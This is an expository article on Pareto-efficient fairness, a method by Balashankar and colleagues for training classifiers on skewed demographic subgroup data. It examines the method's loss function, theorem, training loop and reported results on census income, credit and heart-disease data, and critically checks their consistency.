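# Pareto-efficient fairness for skewed subgroup data: the work of Ananth Balashankar and co-authors

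## The problem: equal accuracy can leave every group worse off

Pareto-efficient fairness (PEF) is a method for training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on data from several demographic groups. Many fair classification methods try to make the classifier perform equally well for every group. PEF instead tries to bring every group's accuracy close to the best attainable for that group. Ananth Balashankar, then a doctoral student at New York University (NYU) and an intern at Google AI, proposed it in 2019 with Alyssa Lees and Chris Welty of Google AI and Lakshminarayanan Subramanian of NYU.

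Balashankar, Lees and colleagues describe the method in four texts. They presented *Pareto-Efficient Fairness for Skewed Subgroup Data* (2019) at the AI for Social Good workshop of the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the workshop's website lists it as one of two best papers. *What is Fair?* (2019), a longer preprint released that October with 1 November on its title page, added more data sets and a fuller account of the theory. *Predicting Angiographic Disease Status*, a manuscript of December 2021 written with Srikanth Jagabathula of NYU's business school, applied the method to heart disease. *The need for transparent demographic group trade-offs*, a paper by Balashankar and Lees for iConference 2022, uses credit and income data.

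### Groups, skewed data and strict equality

The classifiers in these papers are trained on past cases with known answers to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or a borrower is a good credit risk. A group is a set of people who share a combination of sensitive attributes, such as women over 60. A classifier's operating point is its list of accuracies, one for each group.

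Data are skewed when groups differ in size or in how their features relate to the outcome. Of the 920 patients in the heart disease data, 550 are younger men and 45 are older women, so a program can score well overall by learning the younger men's pattern and applying it to everyone.

Strict equality is the requirement that some performance measure be the same for every group. The measure can be accuracy itself. The version that the 2019 papers define formally is equalised odds, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group. Equalised odds then demands

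$$P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y, A=m) = P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y, A=n)$$

for every prediction $\hat{y}$, every outcome $y$ and every pair of groups $m$ and $n$. In a medical case, the program must flag the same share of the truly sick in each group, and the same share of the truly healthy. With two possible outcomes, this amounts to equal false negative rates (the share of true positives marked negative) and equal false positive rates (the share of true negatives marked positive).

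Equalised odds does not guarantee equal accuracy, though the two are easily confused. A test that catches 90% of the sick and clears 60% of the healthy in both groups satisfies equalised odds, but its accuracy is 75% in a group where half the people are sick and 66% in a group where a fifth are. The workshop paper blurs the difference by placing equalised odds on the line where the groups' accuracies are equal. In the October preprint, Balashankar and colleagues correct this and describe the line as what a strict equality criterion requires.

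Exact equality is also the strictest in a range of possible fairness constraints. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, point to the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate need only reach 80% of the highest group's rate. Their training method lets the user set how large a violation to tolerate. An argument against exact equality therefore does not necessarily apply to looser constraints.

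### The emergency-room example

The October preprint opens with a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with chest pain, which looked for symptoms associated with heart attacks separately by race and sex. In white men, heart attacks were associated with pain radiating to the left arm and a feeling of pressure or tightness. In black men they were associated only with sweating, and in white women with no symptom. Balashankar and colleagues infer that a classifier built on such records could reach high accuracy for white men but only 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, for white women and black men.

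If the symptoms carry no information about heart attacks in white women, a program that works from symptoms will flag white women who are having a heart attack exactly as often as white women who are not. Equalised odds then requires the program to flag sick and healthy white men at that same rate, so it can no longer use left-arm pain and tightness to tell them apart. Requiring equal accuracy has the same effect, because accuracy for white men has to fall to 50% to match that for white women. Either requirement makes diagnoses worse for white men without improving them for any white woman.

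The example overstates the evidence. The study tested whether symptoms were associated with a diagnosis and found only modest associations in white men, so the "high accuracy" is a guess. The 50% figure assumes that half the patients have heart attacks. Where heart attacks are rarer, a program that always answers "no" is right most of the time but useless. A hospital would also have electrocardiograms and blood tests. Balashankar and colleagues ask whether anyone should build a classifier in such a situation. Still, if accuracy must be equal across groups, a group for which the features are uninformative limits the accuracy for every group.

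### Pareto efficiency with two groups

Economists call an arrangement Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Likewise, a classifier is Pareto-efficient when no other available classifier raises one group's accuracy without lowering another's. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such classifiers.

Balashankar and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data. Each person has a single number $X$, and the classifier answers "yes" whenever $X$ reaches a threshold $t$. Each value of $t$ gives an operating point for two groups, a and b. The table lists the relevant points, the first four from the 2019 papers and the last from the 2021 manuscript.

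| Objective | Accuracy for a | Accuracy for b |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy for both groups | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best accuracy for a alone | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Best accuracy for b alone | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| PEF | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Highest accuracy for the worst-served group | 0.68 | 0.63 |

PEF's choice beats equality by 11 points for a and 3 points for b, so equality is wasteful here. But the point that is best for b also beats equality, by 3 points for a and 17 for b, and in the 2021 manuscript Balashankar and colleagues list it as the one that ordinary training for overall accuracy would pick. The illustration is therefore a good argument against strict equality but a weaker one for PEF in particular. Efficiency alone cannot choose between the candidates, because (0.83, 0.55) is also efficient and is worse for b than equality. PEF needs a second criterion, and it uses how evenly the groups fall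 short of their own best accuracies.

In the last row, (0.68, 0.63), group b has the same accuracy as under PEF and group a's is three points lower, so the point is inefficient by the usual definition. But the October preprint's definition excludes a point only if another point is more accurate for every group, so it doesn't exclude this one, because PEF is no more accurate for group b.

How much accuracy is lost by requiring equality also depends on the set-up, which allows a single threshold for both groups and no randomness. Agarwal and colleagues use randomised classifiers, which pick one of several rules by lot, because these make better trade-offs attainable. Here, a lottery that applies b's best threshold two times in three, and a's best threshold otherwise, gives both groups an expected accuracy of about 0.70, ten points more than the 0.60 they get from equality under a single threshold.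 Applying b's best threshold three times in five gives 0.71 for a and 0.68 for b, which is better than PEF's own point. Few hospitals would want to diagnose by lot, but the (0.60, 0.60) result evidently depends on restricting the choice to one narrow family of classifiers.

If the program can use group membership, it can apply the best threshold for each group, so a and b no longer conflict and the operating point is (0.83, 0.77). Often it can't, because the attribute is missing when the decision is made or because the law forbids its use.

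### When fairness costs accuracy

How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) related the best accuracy achievable at a given level of fairness to how closely the outcome and the sensitive attribute are aligned. If the features that predict loan repayment also reveal the borrower's sex, a classifier can hardly use them without treating the sexes differently, so making it fair greatly reduces its accuracy. Almost no accuracy is lost when the features that predict repayment reveal little about sex.

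The formal object is what they call the fairness frontier. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, the preprint version, define it as

$$F(\tau) = R(f^*_\tau) - R(f^*_0),$$

where $R$ is the classifier's error, $f^*_\tau$ is the best classifier with fairness of at least $\tau$, and $f^*_0$ is the best classifier with no constraint. The cost is zero up to whatever level of fairness the unconstrained classifier already has, and from there it can only rise or stay level. They work through a toy case in which $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the outcome is positive when $x$ is above 0, and a person belongs to the sensitive group when $x$ is above $t$. At $t = 0$ outcome and group coincide, so a demand for the same share of positive predictions in both groups leaves nothing better than 50% accuracy. As $t$ rises the two come apart and the constraint costs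 less.

These proofs cover demographic parity (equal shares of positive predictions) and equality of opportunity (equal detection rates among actual positives). They do not cover equal accuracy, so they support the case for PEF only by analogy. Balashankar and colleagues also overstate the proofs in the workshop paper, writing that such constraints cannot hold perfectly unless the classifier is perfectly accurate for the groups. Menon and Williamson count a completely random classifier as maximally fair, so the constraint can always be satisfied, and the question is how much accuracy is lost in doing so. The PEF papers call the formula for this loss "disalignment", so a high value means that fairness greatly reduces accuracy, even though the loss is small when outcomes and attributes are disaligned in the ordinary sense.

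### Two curves that share a name

PEF's Pareto frontier has one axis for each group's accuracy and shows the trade-offs between groups. Much of the literature on fair classification uses the term for a different curve, which plots overall accuracy against a measure of unfairness. Agarwal and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest overall error that satisfies a fairness constraint, and loosening that constraint step by step traces this second curve. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) is a recent example of this usage, where "separation" is another term for the condition behind equalised odds.

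Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021) add to the confusion in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* by using "Pareto efficient fairness" and the abbreviation PEF for the second curve. They optimize the overall loss together with one or more fairness measures, and a solution is efficient when no other solution improves one of these without worsening another. They note the clash in terminology and describe the 2019 proposal as a specific fairness notion, whereas their method works with any fairness measure.

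A classifier can be efficient on one curve but not on the other. The two-group illustration shows this if we assume groups of equal size and consider only single thresholds. The point (0.60, 0.60) lies on the second curve because it has no gap between the groups and no other gapless classifier is more accurate. It is not on PEF's frontier, because three other points in the table are better for both groups. The point (0.83, 0.55) is on PEF's frontier but not on the second curve, because (0.63, 0.77) has higher overall accuracy (0.70 versus 0.69) and a smaller gap (0.14 versus 0.28). In the workshop paper, Balashankar and colleagues defend their choice of axes by arguing that two groups' accuracies are directly comparable, while accuracy and a fairness violation are separate metrics that need careful weighing.

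### Levelling down

The complaint about the emergency room is similar to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off improves things in at least one respect, even when nobody benefits. On this view, blinding the sighted would be good in one way, because it would make them equal with the blind. Critics think this refutes the view that equality matters for its own sake. The illustration gives a clear example of levelling down when each group has its own threshold. To get from (0.83, 0.77) to equal accuracy, the program must make extra mistakes about group a, and group b gains nothing from them.

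Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin accept the premise and deny that it is absurd. They think equality is one value among several. Blinding the sighted serves equality but does enormous damage to other values, so no sensible egalitarian recommends it. Someone who holds this view can prefer (0.71, 0.63) to (0.60, 0.60) overall and still regret the remaining eight-point gap.

A more practical objection to PEF is harder to answer. A group's best attainable accuracy depends on the data people chose to collect, so a method that measures each group against its own best treats the effects of past neglect as fixed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project found that certain image recognition models were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for other groups, and better data for that group followed. Balashankar and Lees read this as support for their approach, because the remedy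 raised accuracy for the worst-served group without holding back accuracy for any other group. But the problem was found by comparing groups. If the models had already been as accurate for darker-skinned women as the old data allowed, a comparison with that group's own best would have shown no shortfall.

Strict equality sometimes helps one group while making another worse off. In the credit data, Balashankar and Lees report best accuracies of 91% for older men and 73% for younger women. The Pareto-based choice gives them 89% and 71.4%, and strict equality gives both 73%. Compared with the Pareto-based choice, equality raises accuracy for younger women by 1.6 points and lowers it for older men by 16. Balashankar and Lees grant that either choice might be valid, depending on the context. The levelling-down objection does not apply here, because younger women gain from equality. Pareto efficiency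 cannot settle how much accuracy one group should give up for another.

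## The loss function, the trade-off it picks and the theorem behind it

PEF trains a neural network with the usual loss plus a penalty. The penalty grows when groups fall short of their best attainable accuracies, and when some groups fall further short than others.

### From one group's shortfall to the full loss

Let $f_g$ be the classifier's accuracy for group $g$, and $f_{\text{opt-}g}$ the group's reference accuracy, the best accuracy found for it so far. The group's Pareto loss is its relative shortfall:

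$$\varepsilon_g = 1 - \frac{f_g}{f_{\text{opt-}g}}$$

A group with 72% accuracy and a reference accuracy of 80% has a Pareto loss of 0.10, as does a group with 54% accuracy and a reference accuracy of 60%.

In the October preprint, Balashankar and colleagues define the ideal classifier as the one whose Pareto losses vary least across groups, among all Pareto-efficient classifiers. Finding every efficient classifier is impractical, so they drop that restriction and add the sum of the Pareto losses as a substitute. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the mix:

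$$P = \alpha \sum_g |\varepsilon_g| + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ only the total shortfall counts, and with $\alpha = 0$ only its unevenness. The full loss is

$$L_p = L_{ce} + \lambda P,$$

where $L_{ce}$ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct answers a low probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against overall performance. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary training.

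In the 2021 manuscript, Balashankar and colleagues report using $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, which they chose by cross-validation (comparing settings on data held out from training). They also tried a grid of values on the heart disease data. Overall accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 0$, parity loss was lowest at $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, and Pareto loss was lowest at $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. They leave the choice of setting to medical experts.

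Every group has the same weight in the penalty, whatever its size. If the weights followed population, a shortfall among the 550 younger men in the heart disease data would count twelve times as much as the same shortfall among the 45 older women, and training could neglect the women with little increase in the penalty. Balashankar and colleagues call equal weighting a guard against "the tyranny of the majority", though they let users choose other weights. The cross-entropy part of the loss still averages over people, so the younger men dominate it.

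When a group's accuracy exceeds its reference accuracy, $\varepsilon_g$ is negative. Because the sum uses absolute values, the penalty treats the excess as a shortfall until the reference accuracy is updated.

A larger gap is that the PEF papers describe minimising $L_p$ on every batch of data but don't explain how gradient descent could do this. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Accuracy is a count of correct answers, and a tiny change in the weights usually alters none of them, so accuracy gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The common solution is to replace accuracy with a smooth approximation. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026), for example, replaces yes-or-no predictions with a steep S-shaped curve when computing error rates. The PEF papers give no such approximation.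 Taken literally, their penalty would have no effect on training, so anyone trying to reproduce the method has to guess what its designers used.

### Scoring the two-group illustration

Balashankar and colleagues do not publish penalty scores for their synthetic example, but the scores are easy to calculate. The reference accuracies are 0.83 for group a and 0.77 for group b.

| Operating point (a, b) | Pareto loss, a | Pareto loss, b | Penalty at α = 0 | Penalty at α = 0.5 |
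|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.60), equal accuracy | 0.277 | 0.221 | 0.0008 | 0.249 |
| (0.83, 0.55), best for a | 0 | 0.286 | 0.0204 | 0.153 |
| (0.63, 0.77), best for b | 0.241 | 0 | 0.0145 | 0.128 |
| (0.71, 0.63), labelled PEF | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.0003 | 0.163 |
| (0.68, 0.63), added in 2021 | 0.181 | 0.182 | below 0.0001 | 0.181 |

The variances here divide by the number of groups. Dividing by one fewer, as for a sample variance, leaves both rankings unchanged.

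Among the four points in the 2019 figure, the penalty is lowest at (0.71, 0.63), the point labelled PEF, when $\alpha = 0$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value from 2021, it is lowest at (0.63, 0.77), and (0.83, 0.55) also has a lower penalty than the PEF point. The variances are so small that the sum term dominates when the two terms have equal weight. The PEF point has the lowest penalty only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.14. Cross-entropy is probably also lowest at (0.63, 0.77), since the 2021 manuscript lists that point as the choice of ordinary training. With the published settings, PEF would therefore probably pick the same point as the baseline in the example meant to show how they differ.

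The figure also has a grey band of "fairness relaxation bounds" around the line of equal accuracy. Balashankar and colleagues write that PEF searches the frontier within such bounds, but the loss contains no term for them. A cap of ten percentage points on the accuracy gap between the groups would rule out (0.83, 0.55) and (0.63, 0.77) and leave (0.71, 0.63), but a user would have to impose the cap separately.

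Lowering $\alpha$ also has a drawback. At $\alpha = 0$, the inefficient point in the last row has a lower penalty than (0.71, 0.63) because it has almost no variance. Similarly, Pareto losses of (0.05, 0.15) are better for both groups than (0.20, 0.20), but they have a higher penalty at $\alpha = 0$ because their variance is 0.0025 instead of zero. This is levelling down again, with relative shortfalls in place of accuracies. It cannot happen at $\alpha = 0.5$, because any increase in a group's shortfall raises the penalty. The user therefore has to trade the efficiency encouraged by the sum term against the evenness encouraged by the variance term.

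### Unequal targets in the credit data

The variance is zero whenever every group reaches the same fraction of its own reference accuracy, even if those references are far apart. The 2019 abstracts describe PEF as finding the frontier point closest to equal performance, but that is accurate only when the groups have similar reference accuracies.

The references are far apart in the credit example, at 91% for older men and 73% for younger women. The Pareto-based choice, 89% and 71.4%, leaves each group about 2.2% short of its reference and the two groups 17.6 points apart. Equality puts both groups at 73%, which is 19.8% short of the reference for older men and matches the one for younger women. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.022 for the Pareto-based choice and 0.104 for equality, so the PEF penalty strongly favors the option that is worse for younger women.

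Balashankar and Lees accept either choice, provided the lender states which principle it follows and does not hide the choice behind the aim of minimising overall error. Applicants could then contest the trade-off and appeal against it.

Openness does not answer the objection that PEF sets a low target for a group with poor data. If the lender's records on younger women got worse and the best attainable accuracy for them fell from 73% to 60%, a classifier that was 58.7% accurate for them would have the same 2.2% Pareto loss as before. Using relative shortfalls gives the group a little extra protection, since each percentage point that younger women lose adds 25% more to the sum than a point lost by older men, but the penalty gives no incentive to exceed the reference accuracy.

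The PEF papers offer two remedies. The first is joint training. A model trained on everyone is sometimes more accurate for a small group than a model trained on that group alone, and this raises the reference accuracy used as the group's target. The second is to collect more data. To show where it is needed, Balashankar and Lees rank groups by how many examples a linear classifier would need to learn each group's pattern, then compare that ranking with the groups' actual sizes. For the income data, they recommend gathering more records of white women than of non-white men.

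That recommendation is based on a table that seems to attach the sizes to the wrong groups. The table lists 19,174 non-white women among 32,561 people, or 59%. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) report in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that women of all ethnicities make up 32% of the same data set. The general advice is still sound, but collecting data is not part of the training method, and a Pareto loss near zero gives a lender no reason to start collecting it. Publishing the reference accuracies next to the results would help, because readers could then see the 18-point gap between 91% and 73%.

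### Other ways to choose a point on the frontier

Martinez and colleagues also treat each group's performance as a separate objective, but they protect the worst-off group. Their measure is risk, a group's average loss, written $r_a(h)$ for group $a$ and classifier $h$. From the set $\mathcal{P}$ of Pareto-efficient classifiers they choose

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_a \; r_a(h),$$

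the classifier whose highest group risk is lowest. If older men and younger women were the only groups in the credit data, and accuracy were the measure, this rule would give younger women their full 73% and then make accuracy for older men as high as that allows.

Minimax fairness needs no reference accuracies, so a group's poor data cannot lower its target. However, one hard-to-predict group can determine which model is used for everyone. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care for eight groups, defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived. An ordinarily trained model was right for only 19.0% of the worst-served group. Their method raised this to 72.6%, but accuracy over all patients fell from 89.5% to 76.2%.

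Balashankar and colleagues attribute the point (0.68, 0.63) to this method in their 2021 manuscript. If classifiers are judged by accuracy, this cannot be right, because the rule considers only efficient classifiers and (0.71, 0.63) dominates that point. The rule would rank (0.71, 0.63) and (0.63, 0.77) equally, since the lower accuracy is 0.63 in both.

Tanji and colleagues' method, BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarization), looks for the Pareto-efficient model that does best on a fairness measure chosen by the user. An inner step trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses, $\sum_a \mu_a F_a$. If the weights are all positive, this model is Pareto-efficient, because any model that was better for one group and no worse for the rest would have a lower sum. An outer step adjusts the weights $\mu_a$ to reduce the chosen measure of unfairness. On 102 samples of US census data,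 BADR's average unfairness score was 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for four other ways of choosing an efficient model. All five had an accuracy of about 76%.

Tanji and colleagues also give evidence against PEF's approach of adding a fairness penalty to an ordinary loss. They trained logistic regression classifiers on three samples of employment data, giving the penalty more and more weight. As the weight increased, the models moved away from the frontier of men's and women's losses, so other models were better for both groups. Their penalty compared individuals' predictions and had no counterpart to PEF's sum of shortfalls, so the result counts against PEF mainly at low values of $\alpha$.

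Neither group of researchers discusses PEF, but BADR could implement PEF's original definition more directly than PEF's own loss does. The user would choose the variance of the Pareto losses as the fairness measure, with a smooth substitute for accuracy. BADR's guarantees require strongly convex group losses, such as those of regularised logistic regression, so they would not cover the networks in the PEF experiments.

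### What Theorem 1 claims

In the October preprint, Balashankar and colleagues present a theorem to show that PEF beats strict equality for every group. It concerns a quantity $H(\lambda)$, the "disalignment" between the outcome and the groups. If $H(\lambda)$ approaches 1, the theorem says, then "under convexity assumptions" minimising $L_p$ leads to a Pareto-efficient classifier that is at least as accurate, for every group, as any classifier that satisfies strict equality. The definition is

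$$H(\lambda) = E_X\big[(t - h(X))\,(B^*_\lambda(X) - [\![h(X) > t]\!])\big].$$

Here $h(X)$ is the probability of a positive outcome given the features, and $t$ is the threshold above which an unconstrained classifier predicts a positive outcome. The double brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. $B^*_\lambda$ is the best classifier under a fairness-constrained loss, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that constraint, not the weight of PEF's penalty.

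A person contributes to $H$ only if the two classifiers disagree about them. The contribution is the distance between $h(X)$ and $t$, which is at most the larger of $t$ and $1-t$, so at the usual threshold of 0.5, $H$ cannot exceed 0.5. A coin toss is equally accurate for all groups, so the best constrained classifier need never do worse than a coin toss. That lowers the limit on $H$ to 0.25, so the premise that $H$ approaches 1 can never hold.

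The definitions in Menon and Williamson confirm this reading. They use a cost-sensitive error that weights each missed positive by $1-t$ and each false alarm by $t$, and $H$ is the extra error that the fairness requirement causes. At a threshold of 0.5, every mistake has a weight of one half, so $H$ is half the accuracy lost. In their toy case where outcome and group coincide, fairness cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, and $H$ is 0.25. Perhaps Balashankar and colleagues meant 1 as the largest possible value. The theorem would then cover only data on which a classifier held to equality can do no better than guessing, and beating equality there would be weak evidence about ordinary data.

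### The lemmas

The proof outline starts with convergence. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent heads for the lowest point and cannot get stuck elsewhere. Balashankar and colleagues borrow a lemma about penalties in regression, which shows that a convex loss plus a certain convex penalty is still convex. But they trained networks with three hidden layers, whose loss is not convex in the weights. Martinez and colleagues note that a rich class of networks can be treated as convex in its outputs, because some network can match any blend of two others, while the space of weights, where gradient descent works, may be highly non-convex.

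The lemma also needs a penalty that splits into separate terms, one for each group, and the variance does not. With two groups it equals $(\varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b)^2/4$, which includes a product of $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ when expanded.

The next step is to show that the method can find every point on the frontier. Balashankar and colleagues rely on a result about minimising a weighted distance from the reference accuracies,

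$$\Big(\sum_g w_g\,|f_g - f_{\text{opt-}g}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If the frontier has the shape $f_1^{p_1} + f_2^{p_2} + \dots = C$, then any $p$ at least as large as the largest exponent can reach every point on it. In the workshop supplement, Balashankar and colleagues argue that real data always meet this condition, because the exponents can shrink towards zero. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the sum approaches the number of groups.

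But then the equation holds for every classifier, efficient or not. With exponents of 0.001, the sum is 1.999 for all five points in the illustration, and also for a pair of coin tosses. The equation therefore can't be used to work out the frontier's shape or, from that, which $p$ is large enough.

The illustration is a counterexample for $p = 1$, the plain sum. The point (0.71, 0.63) lies below the line between (0.63, 0.77) and (0.83, 0.55), so for any weights, one of those two has a better weighted sum. Also, reaching different frontier points requires different weights, and the supplement sets them all to 1.

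The last lemma relates PEF's gain over equality to the steepness of the fairness frontier, Menon and Williamson's curve of accuracy lost to fairness. In the workshop supplement, the gain never shrinks as the curve gets steeper. The October preprint makes the stronger claim that the gain is proportional to the steepness, based on a geometric argument it does not spell out. In both versions, a steep curve is not sufficient, since the new point must also be better for every group.

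The credit example fails that test because younger women do better under equality, which the theorem's conclusion rules out. For minimax fairness, Martinez and colleagues prove the guarantee that Theorem 1 was meant to give, without needing $H$ or convexity. The minimax classifier makes the highest group risk as low as possible, so a classifier with equal risks for all groups cannot have a common risk below that value. No group's risk under the minimax classifier exceeds that value, so no group would do better under equality.

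## The training loop and what the experiments show

PEF's loss measures each group against a reference accuracy, which is unknown when training starts. The PEF papers therefore use a training loop, Algorithm 1, that estimates the references and raises them during training.

### Algorithm 1

1. Train a decoupled model for each group, using only that group's data and ordinary cross-entropy. Its accuracy on the group is the first reference accuracy.
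2. Train a joint model on all groups with the full PEF loss.
3. Measure the joint model's accuracy for each group.
4. If it beats any group's reference accuracy, raise that reference to the new figure and return to step 2. If it beats none, stop.

In the workshop paper, Balashankar and colleagues say they start from decoupled models because joint training can favour majority groups over small ones. During joint training, every batch contains the groups in their overall proportions. A batch of 64 patients from the heart disease data would include about three older women. The model's accuracy on those three could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so the penalty would be based on a very rough estimate for the smallest group.

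References can rise but never fall, and they can come from different rounds, so there may be no single model that reaches all of them. Similarly, no single threshold gave both 0.83 and 0.77 in the two-group illustration.

The loop also makes a Pareto loss of zero easier to reach. If the joint model beats every reference in one round, its own accuracies become the new references, so its Pareto loss is zero by definition. If further training then leaves the model unchanged, it beats no reference and the loop stops. A mediocre model would end the same way if the decoupled models were worse. A final loss of zero therefore means only that PEF has found nothing better so far. Rival methods get no extra rounds, and they are judged against references that PEF's rounds can raise.

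In the 2021 manuscript, Balashankar and colleagues update the references using accuracy on a held-out test set. The test data therefore affect both the targets and when training ends, so test accuracy is no longer an independent check. The pseudocode also returns the last model trained, even if an earlier one was more accurate for every group.

### Results on the income data

The Adult data set contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Balashankar and colleagues split people into four groups by race and gender and trained networks with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They compared PEF with the baseline and two fairness methods. The first, adapted from work by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, penalises each group's deviation from overall accuracy, which is softer than strict equality. The second, an adversarial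 method from Alex Beutel and colleagues, trains part of the network to predict each person's group and the rest to make that prediction fail.

The 2019 papers number the four groups without naming them. In the 2022 paper, Balashankar and Lees list white men (2,129), non-white men (8,642), white women (2,616) and non-white women (19,174), in that order. These sizes add up to 32,561, the number of rows that OpenML gives for Adult's training file. But *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) puts white men at 60% of Adult's complete records, white women at 26%, non-white men at 8% and non-white women at 6%. The 2022 sizes match these shares almost exactly if the labels are reversed, which would make groups 1 to 4 non-white women, white women, non-white men and white men.

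This invalidates the recommendation to gather more records of white women than of non-white men. If Balashankar and Lees swapped only the sizes of the two groups, the Adult dataset already has more white women than non-white men, as their ranking requires. If they swapped the labels of whole rows, the recommendation should be to gather more records of non-white men instead.

The next table uses the corrected names. Its last row, for a program that always predicts "low income", comes from the income counts in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022).

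| Model | Non-white women | White women | Non-white men | White men | Overall | False positive rate | False negative rate | Parity loss | Pareto loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.630 | 0.253 | 0.747 | 0.199 | 0.016 |
| Equality penalty | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.806 | 0.778 | 0.619 | 0.283 | 0.712 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| Adversarial | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.780 | 0.648 | 0.224 | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
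| PEF | 0.935 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.797 | 0.678 | 0.165 | 0.830 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Reference accuracy | 0.934 | 0.894 | 0.815 | 0.783 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Always "low income" | 0.924 | 0.878 | 0.776 | 0.676 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | – | – |

PEF has the highest accuracy for every group, beating the baseline by 4.5, 3.2, 2.6 and 1.3 points. It also has the highest parity loss, because the groups that already had the highest accuracy gained the most.

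### Two sets of numbers in one table

The following checks are not in the PEF papers and need only arithmetic on the published figures. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size, so the baseline's overall accuracy must lie between its lowest and highest group accuracies, 0.784 and 0.890, but the table gives 0.630. With the groups' real shares, overall accuracy would be about 0.82 for the baseline, 0.81 for the equality penalty and 0.84 for PEF.

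The error rates are just as odd. A classifier that marks a quarter of people at random as high earners has a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 75%. The two rates add up to 1 for any classifier that guesses at random, whatever share it marks. In the four published rows they add up to between 0.993 and 1.000, so by this measure none of the models learned anything about income.

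These error rates do agree with the overall accuracies. About 24% of people in Adult have high incomes, so PEF's rates imply an accuracy of 0.76 × 0.835 + 0.24 × 0.170, or 0.675, close to the published 0.678. The parity losses instead agree with the group accuracies. They require an overall accuracy of about 0.80 for the baseline and 0.82 for PEF, which would make both classifiers competent, whereas the error rates and published overall accuracies indicate random guessing.

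One possible cause is that the code compared predictions with the wrong people's answers when it calculated the overall figures. In that case, PEF's rise from 0.630 to 0.678 would only mean that it marked fewer people as high earners, about 17% instead of 25%. Marking nobody as a high earner would score even higher, at 0.76 on the full dataset, according to *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024). Balashankar and Lees (2022) report a 9.5% gain in overall accuracy, which matches the rise from 0.619 to 0.678. The gain is about 4% when calculated from the group accuracies.

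The Pareto losses don't follow the published formula either. The rival methods' losses of 0.133 and 0.077 are sums of plain differences from the reference accuracies, with any accuracy above the reference counted as zero. The same calculation gives 0.055 for the baseline, not the reported 0.016. Counting an excess as zero is sensible, because the formula's absolute values would penalise PEF for beating its targets, giving it a loss of 0.078 compared with 0.064 for the baseline. But PEF beats all four references in the table, which should have triggered another round under Algorithm 1. The references shown are evidently those of the separately trained models.

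### How strong was the baseline?

The group accuracies are the best evidence for PEF, but the baseline is weak. For non-white women, the baseline's accuracy is 0.890, lower than the 0.924 from always answering "low income". In the October preprint, Balashankar and colleagues also report results for smaller networks. Each cell below gives PEF's accuracy first and the baseline's second.

| Group | One hidden layer (64 units) | Two hidden layers (128 and 64) | Three hidden layers (256, 128 and 64) |
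|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 0.923 / 0.929 | 0.902 / 0.925 | 0.935 / 0.890 |
| White women | 0.898 / 0.914 | 0.884 / 0.909 | 0.915 / 0.883 |
| Non-white men | 0.812 / 0.849 | 0.820 / 0.849 | 0.844 / 0.818 |
| White men | 0.733 / 0.809 | 0.781 / 0.805 | 0.797 / 0.784 |

With the two smaller networks, the baseline beats PEF in all four groups. Balashankar and colleagues conclude that PEF gains more as networks grow, because a larger network can learn more group-specific patterns. But much of the reversal comes from the baseline getting worse, since it loses two to four points in every group when the network gets its largest layer. Weighted by group size, the smallest baseline's overall accuracy is about 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the best PEF model. The smallest baseline also beats three of the four reference accuracies, so those three were not the best found so far.

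The way the 2022 paper compares models may explain the drop. Balashankar and Lees varied the network's depth, learning rate, regularisation and training data, and repeated each run with different random starts. They averaged all the unconstrained results for the baseline but picked the best PEF model from the sweep. The best of many runs usually beats the average, even if the fairness penalty has no effect. The 2019 paper reports identical error rates and losses, so its comparison may have the same flaw.

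Unequal baselines are a common problem in this field. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained and tested about 11,000 models on six data sets and found two errors that had confounded earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Some methods had looked better because they started from a more accurate model. Others had been allowed to violate the fairness constraint more than the method they were compared with.

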